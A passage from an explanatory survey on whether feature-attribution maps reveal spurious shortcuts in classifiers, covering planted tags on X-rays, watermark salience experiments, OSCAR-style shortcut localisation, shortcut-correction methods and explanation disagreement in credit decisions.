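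On online comments labelled for toxicity, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Six of the patterns involved words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points in one BERT model. These figures overstate the effect of each pattern, because a single edit removed all the patterns present in a comment. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten were still confirmed for BERT. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, about 67 points. *UNMASK* counts this pattern as spurious too, although an insult is a fairly good reason to call a comment toxic. The edits can show that a model depends on a pattern, but a person has to judge whether the pattern is a legitimate reason for the label.

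## Tags on X-rays: looking for a spurious feature nobody has named

Unlike the researchers who planted words in film reviews, a developer checking a newly trained model usually doesn't know which spurious feature to look for in the attributions. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and will soon be used in a hospital. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital tag visible in the images. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of the network's predictions would lead her to the tag.

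### X-ray networks with a planted signal

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: sorting 12,282 X-rays of children's hands into five bone-age categories, from infancy to post-puberty; grading arthritis in 5,778 knee X-rays; and recognising ten breeds of dog. To plant a shortcut, they altered the training images of a single class. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every hand X-ray labelled pre-puberty. The other two shortcuts were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

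They then measured how strongly each network relied on the signal. They took images that the network had placed in other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class $j$ in which they had planted it:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl[f(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr].$$

A network counted as spurious if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

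Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation. They tested no perturbation methods, so the results do not cover occlusion, LIME or SHAP. They also tested two explanations that do not score pixels. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. It finds the direction in the network's hidden layers that separates those images from others, and checks how the class score changes in that direction. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affects the network's error on a given test image.

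The paper evaluates the attribution maps with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the average SSIM scores for bone age.

| What is compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
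| Spurious network's map of a tagged image, with the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, with the tag's true location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious network's map of a blurred image, with the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Tag-reliant and normal networks' maps of an untagged image, with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

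### When the developer suspects a visible signal

An engineer who already suspects the tag can look at maps of tagged images. All four methods highlight the tag fairly well when the network relies on it (first row of the table), but they also highlight it when the network does not (second row).

She would have to tell the networks apart by the gap between the two rows, which is small. It ranges from 0.09 to 0.21 for bone age and is only 0.01 for SmoothGrad on knee X-rays (0.49 against 0.48). On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag's location better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

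Some of these false alarms may be faithful explanations. The normal networks had never seen a tag in training, and a low spurious score means only that adding one rarely changes the predicted class to a particular alternative, so the tag could still shift the probabilities a little. But the engineer wants to know whether the network learned to use the tag as a sign of the class, and a highlighted tag isn't enough to tell. The next section covers watermark experiments on what else can make a map highlight a region.

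TCAV gave fewer false alarms. Its scores showed when networks relied on the tag or the stripes, and did not suggest that the normal networks used them.

Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to use attributions only to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, and only when the image contains that signal and the attribution explains the class the signal is thought to indicate. A map that explains the score for "late puberty", or a map of an untagged hand, is the wrong one to inspect. With TCAV, the developer must supply the tag as a concept and test it against the class it is thought to indicate. With influence functions, the developer must use a tagged test image and check whether the top-ranked training images are tagged too.

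Given the false alarms, even a map that meets both conditions is weak confirmation. An engineer who can name the tag can test for it better by pasting it onto untagged X-rays and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to decide which of their networks were spurious in the first place. Attribution maps would be more valuable for finding a signal she hasn't thought of.

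### When the signal is known but hard to see

Attribution failed on the blurred background even though the researchers knew where to look. The maps' similarity to the blurred area was between 0.13 and 0.21 for bone age and no higher than 0.35 on any task. TCAV also did poorly at detecting the blur when the researchers supplied it as a concept.

The size of the background does not explain the failure. In an earlier study described below, the same four attribution methods scored 0.58 to 0.70 on photographs where the spurious feature was a whole background of sky or bamboo, but 0.29 to 0.35 on dog photographs with a blurred background. Even if a map did highlight the background, the engineer could not tell from it that the blur mattered.

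The figures for blur are less certain than those for the tag. An appendix table in the 2022 paper gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age, and Adebayo and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their written conclusions match the lower figures.

### When nobody has named the signal

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an engineer who doesn't know about the signal by comparing the spurious network's maps with the normal network's on images without the signal. If the maps look alike, she has no reason to suspect the spurious network. The researchers conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe.

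The numbers support this clearly only for guided backpropagation, whose maps had a similarity of 0.75 (last row of the table). For the other three methods the similarity was weak, between 0.35 and 0.39, so the two networks' maps did differ. The difference might come from the shortcut or from training two networks separately. Comparing two normal networks would help to show which. The engineer has only one network, so she cannot see that its maps differ from those of a sound one. She would have to notice something wrong in the maps themselves, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

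The other explanations did no better. For bone age, the TCAV concepts were the parts of the hand a radiologist inspects, such as the finger joints and the wrist. Unless the tag was one of the concepts, the scores of the spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. Influence functions could even be falsely reassuring. One common check is whether the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image, and networks that relied on a planted signal did better on it.

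However, this test equates an unknown feature with an absent one. Every pre-puberty image in the training set carried the tag, so an engineer who looked at maps of a few training images would have seen it highlighted, even if nobody had named it. The negative result applies best to someone who only has images from elsewhere, such as a hospital that doesn't use the tag.

### What people conclude from the maps

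Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers, not X-ray networks, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") on whether they would recommend each one for deployment. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
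|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the spurious network. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it one point below the normal network, even without a warning. But people who had a warning and no explanation rated it one point above the normal network, so a one-point difference may mean little. A rating of 3 also leaves the decision open, and the network might well go into use.

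Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had already found a gap between what the maps show and what people decide in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had clearly learned the shortcut.

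They compared maps from 15 attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. Thirteen methods had similarities between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they had been by far the best methods in the retraining tests of Hooker and colleagues. Under a looser standard, which weighted the ideal map by an attribution for the background without the animal, all 15 scored at least 0.78 and VarGrad came first with 0.98. Most methods' maps did reflect the spurious background, but whether those from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did depends on the standard.

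In the accompanying study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. When they saw plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, their median rating fell from 4 for a normal network to 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants who judged the spurious network said that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected networks with other defects, such as wrong training labels, much more firmly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A network that uses a shortcut usually gives correct answers on images where the shortcut holds, so people can detect the problem only from the maps.

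### When maps did help people

Whether people would recommend a network depends on both their understanding of it and their tolerance for risk. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding more directly, in experiments with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the network's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without maps. The utility of a method is the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no maps, averaged over the sessions, so a value above 1 means that the maps helped.

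Only one of the three datasets involved a known bias. It was used to repeat the husky and wolf experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, with a network that relied on the background. The network misclassified half of the images shown, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict the network's answer. The second dataset contained leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot easily tell apart. The third contained ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

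| Map shown | Husky or wolf (biased) | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For the biased network, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad improved people's predictions by a statistically significant amount. By the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. On leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, but no method helped on foxes.

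The husky and wolf result is good evidence that attribution can help people notice a model's shortcut from examples. The conditions were favourable, because the background was present in every image and, as in the original experiment, easy to recognise. This is a reason to distinguish a signal that nobody has named from one that is missing from the images people inspect.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether a common faithfulness score based on deleting pixels predicts which maps will help. The score was only weakly related to how useful the maps were, and the relationship may have been negative. The least useful methods on the first two datasets were among the best by this score. Six methods on three datasets are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results give developers good reason not to choose a method for finding biases by its deletion score alone.

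They found that the visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. An attribution map shows where the evidence is, but not what about it matters. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network uses their shape, size or colour. The blurred X-rays have the same problem.

### Combining maps from many images

Experts cannot see some spurious features even when they look at the right part of the image. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) therefore look for patterns across a whole test set. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks. The first is the network being audited, such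 as one that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The second learns the same task from data in which the sexes are balanced, and the third learns to predict sex.

OSCAR computes an attribution map from each network for every test image, divides the map into regions, and ranks the regions by their average score. The median rank of each region over all the images gives one profile per network. A regression then removes from the audited network's profile, and from the sex-predicting network's profile, whatever the balanced network's profile can explain. The correlation between the two remainders is

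$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z^{\text{audit}}_r\, z^{\text{sex}}_r,$$

where $n$ is the number of regions and $z_r$ is the standardised remainder for region $r$. A high value means that the audited network departs from the balanced one in the same places that matter for predicting sex. Each term of the sum is one region's contribution, so the terms can be drawn as a map.

Suppose the balanced network's profile predicts that a region near the breast will rank 120th in both other networks, but the region actually ranks 10th in the audited network and 5th in the one that predicts sex. Both remainders are large and have the same sign, so the region makes a large positive contribution. Subtracting the balanced profile should also reduce false alarms like those from the hospital tag, since a region that every network's map highlights mostly cancels out.

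Achara and colleagues trained the audited networks on data where the label almost always went with sex. The correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for a hair-colour task on face photographs, and 0.89 for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. It fell as they added training images that broke the pattern, reaching roughly zero for X-rays and negative values for faces. The maps for faces concentrated on the lower face, while those for X-rays were more diffuse, possibly because breast tissue casts a wide shadow.

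OSCAR tested whether the highlighted regions matter to the predictions by reducing the weight of those regions inside the audited network and increasing the weight of regions linked to the task. In one face network, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 21% to 75%, while shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another. OSCAR's explanation of the X-ray networks therefore has much less support than its explanation of the face networks.

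The method also requires images that line up, so that a region shows roughly the same part of the body each time. The attribution maps must already be informative, because averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. The correlation ignores the size of the remainders, so it can be high even if the audited network differs little from the balanced one. Most importantly, somebody has to name the attribute, label every image with it, and find enough data to train a balanced network. OSCAR can therefore help find a signal that is hard to see, but only if somebody already suspects the attribute it is tied to. This could still help the engineer with the knee X-rays, who might suspect "hospital" as a source of bias, and have records of it, without guessing that the network uses a printed tag.

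A single map for the whole dataset can hide shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends OSCAR by making the same comparison for each image separately. Each image gets one map of regions linked to the attribute and one of regions linked to the task. The researchers keep the positive contributions, join the two maps, and sort the results into recurring patterns, usually eight per dataset. Their preferred sorting method lets an image belong partly to several patterns.

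They applied this to faces, chest X-rays, birds, tissue slides and skin lesions. In one group of faces, nine of the ten most typical images showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the network misclassified nine of the ten. The groups also helped find errors in new images. The 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors, although learning which groups were risky required images with known labels.

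Tests that covered parts of the images gave mixed results. One chest X-ray network was 41 percentage points more accurate on its best subgroup than on its worst. Covering the regions that the group maps linked to sex narrowed this gap by 5.9 points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7. Covering regions chosen from maps made for each image narrowed it by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random regions. On tissue slides, covering the supposed shortcut regions widened the gap. Covering task regions lowered accuracy more than covering random ones in nearly every case, so the maps seem better at finding legitimate evidence than shortcuts.

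Changing the weight of regions inside the network worked better. For a second type of chest X-ray network, one round of changes narrowed a gap of 37 points by 13, and five rounds narrowed it by 20 with almost no loss of accuracy. This is evidence that the maps can guide a repair, but it does not show that every highlighted region is a shortcut. A region also stands out if both networks use it *less* than the balanced network's profile predicts, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. For this reason, Achara and colleagues warn against reading the maps as causal evidence.

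Their method still needs someone to name the attribute. They suggest using other tools to find groups of images on which the network fails, then testing the attributes those images share. This can work only if the test set contains images for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as pre-puberty X-rays without the tag.

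## Watermarks on photographs: what makes an attribution map highlight a region

Attribution maps have exposed at least one spurious feature that nobody had named beforehand. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs in 20 categories. The first, a Fisher vector classifier, is an older design that summarises local edge patterns in eight areas of a photograph and passes the summaries to a linear model. The second was a neural network trained first on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision scores of 80.5% and 81.6%.

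The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of the output assigned to unit $j$, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The pixels' shares add up to the output.

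On one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found similar watermarks on about 20% of the horse photographs. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the watermarks.

The two maps came from different versions of LRP, so part of the contrast could have come from the method. Edited photographs gave better evidence. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse when the watermark was removed, while the network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also detected a horse when the watermark was pasted onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow. The map had identified the watermark as a feature to test, and the edits, which do not depend on LRP, established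 that the classifier relied on it.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question how much we can learn about a classifier from a map that highlights a watermark. A watermark is bright and has sharp edges, so a map might highlight it whether or not the classifier had learned to use it.

### One watermark in three training sets

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent logo appears as a watermark near the top of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it is a clue to the label. In the second, it appears on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carries no information about the label. The third has no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance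 that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the label.

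Clark and colleagues then explained every test photograph twice, with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), deconvolution (a gradient variant that passes only positive signals back through the network) and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε adds a small stabilising term to the denominator of the formula above, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. For each map, they divided the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermark's position by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 2 means these pixels received twice the average importance. The table gives the average ratios for dog photographs with the watermark, and those for cats are slightly higher.

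| Method | Informative watermark in training | Uninformative watermark in training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

The first column is only a little above the second, and the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned about cats and dogs, the first column would be well above the others. Across the three kinds of network, the presence or absence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratios, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that what stands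 out in the test image influences attribution far more than what the network has learned.

The second figure understates the effect of training because it pools photographs with and without the watermark. The large difference between the two groups adds to the total variation, so training accounts for a smaller share of it. Judging from the averages and standard errors that Clark and colleagues report, training would account for roughly 9% to 19% of the variation among marked photographs alone. The shortcut was also fairly weak, since one in five cat photographs had the watermark and one in five dog photographs lacked it.

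Even so, the difference would hardly help a developer, who has only one network. A ratio of 1.7 for integrated gradients could easily come from a network with the shortcut or one without it. The engineer had the same problem with the false alarms on X-rays with hospital tags.

### Edges, bright pixels and the baseline

Clark and colleagues compared the maps with a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the network. At each pixel, the filter adds the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so it gives zero in uniform areas. Its ratio for marked dogs was 1.58, close to the 1.64 of integrated gradients for networks trained with an uninformative watermark. The raw pixel values, used as an explanation, gave 1.39.

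As with the edge detector that Tomsett and colleagues tested, this resemblance doesn't prove that the attributions ignore the network. The ratio for integrated gradients did vary between networks, from 1.64 to 2.31.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the usual coding of black as 0 and white as 1, then trained new networks on the same photographs. The pictures look the same to a person when displayed correctly, and every AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its earlier value. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned *less* importance to the watermark's position when the watermark was there than when it was not. Integrated gradients did the same for the two kinds of network that had seen watermarks in training. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned extra importance to the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to raw values.

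The baseline can account for much of the reversal, because integrated gradients scales each pixel's score by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which here is zero. The watermark lightens a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9, which in the reversed coding is a change from 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.2. If the average gradient stays the same, the pixel's score rises by 60% to 80% in the original coding and falls by as much in the reversed one. Reversing the coding therefore has the same effect as replacing a black baseline with a white one.

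"Salience" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, since the watermark is equally conspicuous under both codings. For these three methods, much of a pixel's importance seems to depend on how far its value is from zero. This fault is more specific than a tendency to highlight eye-catching features, and a developer can check for it by changing the baseline.

Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the lightness of whole photographs. They coded 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles by hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on it had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer associated with the label.

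Darkness and brightness were equally good clues in that training set, so both should have raised the importance of the lightness values. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, whatever the training set, which is again what multiplying by the input value would produce. Deconvolution, which does not multiply by the input value, came closer to the desired result. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened photographs, and only for networks that had learned the shortcut. It showed no such advantage on watermarks, so this is a weak reason to prefer it.

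### Did the networks respond to the watermark?

The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training but, like the normal X-ray networks shown a tag, may have reacted to it anyway. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 when half of each class carried the watermark, and 0.85 when most dogs and few cats did. Marking mostly dogs lowered the AUROC most, so the watermark probably pushed the outputs towards "cat", since a push towards "dog" would have raised it. A map that highlights the watermark could then be faithful, and a developer could learn from it that watermarks disturb the network. The developer would be wrong only to conclude that the network had learned a shortcut from its training data.

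Clark and colleagues do not report how much the watermark changed a network's output on individual photographs. They give only the AUROC over whole test sets, which can hide changes that leave the ranking of the photographs intact. Yet their attributions already contain the missing figure. Integrated gradients adds up to the output minus the baseline's output, and both versions of a photograph have the same baseline, so

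$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x_{\text{marked}}) - \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x_{\text{clean}}) = s(x_{\text{marked}}) - s(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Taking absolute values before averaging discards the sign of each pixel's score. If two neighbouring pixels score +3 and −3, their combined contribution is zero, but their average absolute score is 3. A watermark made of such pairs would look important even if it left the output unchanged. The ratio would also be the same for a watermark that counts towards "dog" in one network and towards "cat" in another.

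Signed maps can show this difference. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to recognise smiling faces in photographs that all carried a watermark, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. In their LRP maps, a bold watermark counted for "smiling" and against "not smiling", as expected if the network had learned the shortcut. These are selected examples, without the control networks that Clark and colleagues used, but they show whether the watermark counted for or against each class, which absolute values do not.

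The networks trained with an uninformative watermark are stronger evidence for Clark and colleagues' conclusion. Their AUROC stayed at 0.89 on all three kinds of test data, yet most methods still gave the watermark over 1.6 times the typical importance. This may be partly because the watermark acted as a suppressor, like the background in the earlier lighting example. A pixel under a translucent logo mixes the logo with the animal's fur. A network can recover the fur by estimating the logo's brightness from nearby pixels and subtracting it. If this works well, the network uses the logo's pixels but gives the same answer with or without the logo. A map that highlights those pixels is faithful, and a developer who stopped the network from using them would probably make the network worse.

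Clark and colleagues argue that if suppression were the main cause, the watermark should get more importance in these networks than in networks trained without watermarks. They found the opposite. This is not very strong evidence against suppression as the main cause, because the watermark seems to have disturbed the networks trained without it for a different reason.

This disagreement comes from two standards for a good map: whether it is faithful to the model, and whether the features it highlights are statistically associated with the label. Clark and colleagues want the second. A suppressor has no such association, so a map that highlights one fails their standard even if it is faithful. They point out that tests that remove highly scored features give higher scores to maps that highlight suppressors, because removing a suppressor changes the model's output.

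A feature is a shortcut only if the model responds to it and it is associated with the label in the training data. Editing photographs can test the response, and counting how often the feature occurs with each label can test the association. The results of Clark and colleagues are good evidence that a highlighted watermark does not establish the association, but weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful.

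Another experiment by Lapuschkin and colleagues shows that LRP maps can change with what a network has learned. They trained networks to play Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and saved 200 snapshots of each network during training. They then used every snapshot to compute maps for the same recorded frames. The ball gained importance first, then the paddle. After about 40 to 50 rounds of training, so did the tunnels at the sides of the wall, which the networks had learned to dig for higher scores. Because the frames were the same, brightness and edges cannot explain the change. Plain gradient maps gave the tunnels no importance at any stage.

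Salience can also affect what people notice in a map, since a blank strip of sky is much easier to overlook than a watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes without noticing the evidence in them that their neural network used the borders of aeroplane photographs. Their software had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge, which for aeroplanes usually produced strips of plain blue sky. They discovered the shortcut only with SpRAy, which sorts the maps of many images into groups with similar patterns. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

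### When the missing feature is the cue

A model can also treat the absence of a feature as evidence. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no added square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. On one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. A developer could not tell from this map that the missing square had influenced the prediction.

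A map could still highlight the empty corner if the baseline contains the square. Let $x$ be 1 if the square is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the score for "cow" be $1 - x$. For a photograph without the square, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the corner an attribution of 0, because the input equals the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the attribution is $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$, the full effect of the missing square. But a developer would have to suspect the square already to choose that baseline.

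The watermark was always in the same place, so for cat and dog networks with the shortcut, its absence was as good a clue to "cat" as its presence was to "dog". But on photographs without the watermark, the maps barely highlighted the area where it would have been. That area received 1.00 to 1.17 times the typical importance, compared with 0.97 to 1.08 for networks trained with an uninformative watermark.

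Bacha and George look for the cue in the training photographs instead. They measure how closely a training photograph is connected to a test photograph by

$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the network's error on each photograph and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. If $S$ is positive, a small training step that reduces the error on the training photograph should also reduce the error on the test photograph. If it is negative, the step should increase that error. They then take the gradient of $S$ with respect to the training photograph's pixels, which gives a map of the parts that matter to the connection. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training photograph was a sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

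This is a promising way to find a cue that is missing from the test image, but the evidence is one example and a comparison with one attribution method. A red square is also as conspicuous as a watermark. Training a second network with the square on both sheep and cows would show whether the map highlights the square only when it distinguishes the two animals.

A larger experiment used small photographs of dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch on a growing share of the training dogs. As the share rose, the networks misclassified more ships that carried the patch, and the attribution maps of the training photographs concentrated more on it. The test photographs contained the patch, so the experiment does not show what happens when the cue is absent. The maps may have concentrated more on the patch partly because more training photographs had one to highlight.

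### Using maps to repair a model

Delzer and Bender tested whether developers can remove a shortcut once they have found it. They compared five correction methods on nine versions of five image datasets, most of them limited to 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of the smiling task, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one. Only eight training images and two validation images showed a smiling face with a faint watermark, and the same numbers showed an unsmiling face with a bold one.

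Four of the methods need to know which images contain the spurious feature:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of label and feature.
- Group DRO gives more weight in training to the combinations with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the feature from one of the network's hidden layers.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

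The fifth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits each image until the network's prediction changes. If an expert judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

The table gives the accuracy on the smiling task, averaged over the four combinations of expression and watermark. The last column uses watermark labels that Delzer and Bender obtained by sorting attribution maps with SpRAy.

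| Correction | True watermark labels | Labels from attribution maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 57.5% | 54.0% |
| Group DRO | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| P-ClArC | 65.9% | 64.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| CFKD, which needs no such labels | 79.6% | 79.6% |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine dataset versions. But a network trained on balanced data took the place of the human expert, which gave CFKD reliable judgements about the images that the biased training data lacked. In practice, a person would have to make these judgements.

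Attribution maps were a poor source of labels. SpRAy did not produce usable groups for four of the nine versions, including both versions of a hair-colour task in which the spurious feature was gender, which affects many parts of a face at once. Even where the groups were usable, finding them sometimes took extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have obtained the same results.

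The small validation sets also made it hard to choose the best settings. If an unusual combination has only two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one prediction that is correct by chance can decide which settings look best. This may be why Group DRO did better with the error-prone labels from attribution maps than with the true ones. A developer with so few counterexamples could find the watermark and apply a correction but have no reliable way to tell whether it had worked.

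## Which reason a refused borrower is given

A developer who finds a watermark in an attribution map can edit the photograph and rerun the model to see whether the watermark mattered, but a refused borrower cannot run the lender's model. In the United States, the lender sends a short list of reasons, which the borrower uses to decide which debt to pay down or which entry in the credit record to check. If two attribution methods rank the application's inputs differently, the reasons on that list can depend on which method the lender chose.

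### How practitioners settle disagreements

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the values did, because nearly all of them thought that values from different methods are not comparable. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

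Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Four of them compare the top $k$ features of two explanations $a$ and $b$. The simplest is feature agreement:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. Suppose one explanation of a refusal lists bankruptcy (+0.5), income (−0.3) and loan size (+0.2), and another lists bankruptcy (−0.4), credit age (+0.3) and income (−0.2). Feature agreement is 2/3, rank agreement and sign agreement are each 1/3, and signed rank agreement is 0. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, which need not be the top ones.

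The team applied six attribution methods to models trained on two tables of data. The first described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system, had rated each defendant high-risk. The second described 1,000 German loan applicants by 20 features. For a neural network on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some predictions. Agreement was generally lower on the loan data, possibly because 20 features leave more room to differ than seven. Agreement is easy to overrate when there are few features, because two random lists of five features out of seven would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average.

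The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The theory of Han and colleagues predicts this split, because the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by the features' values.

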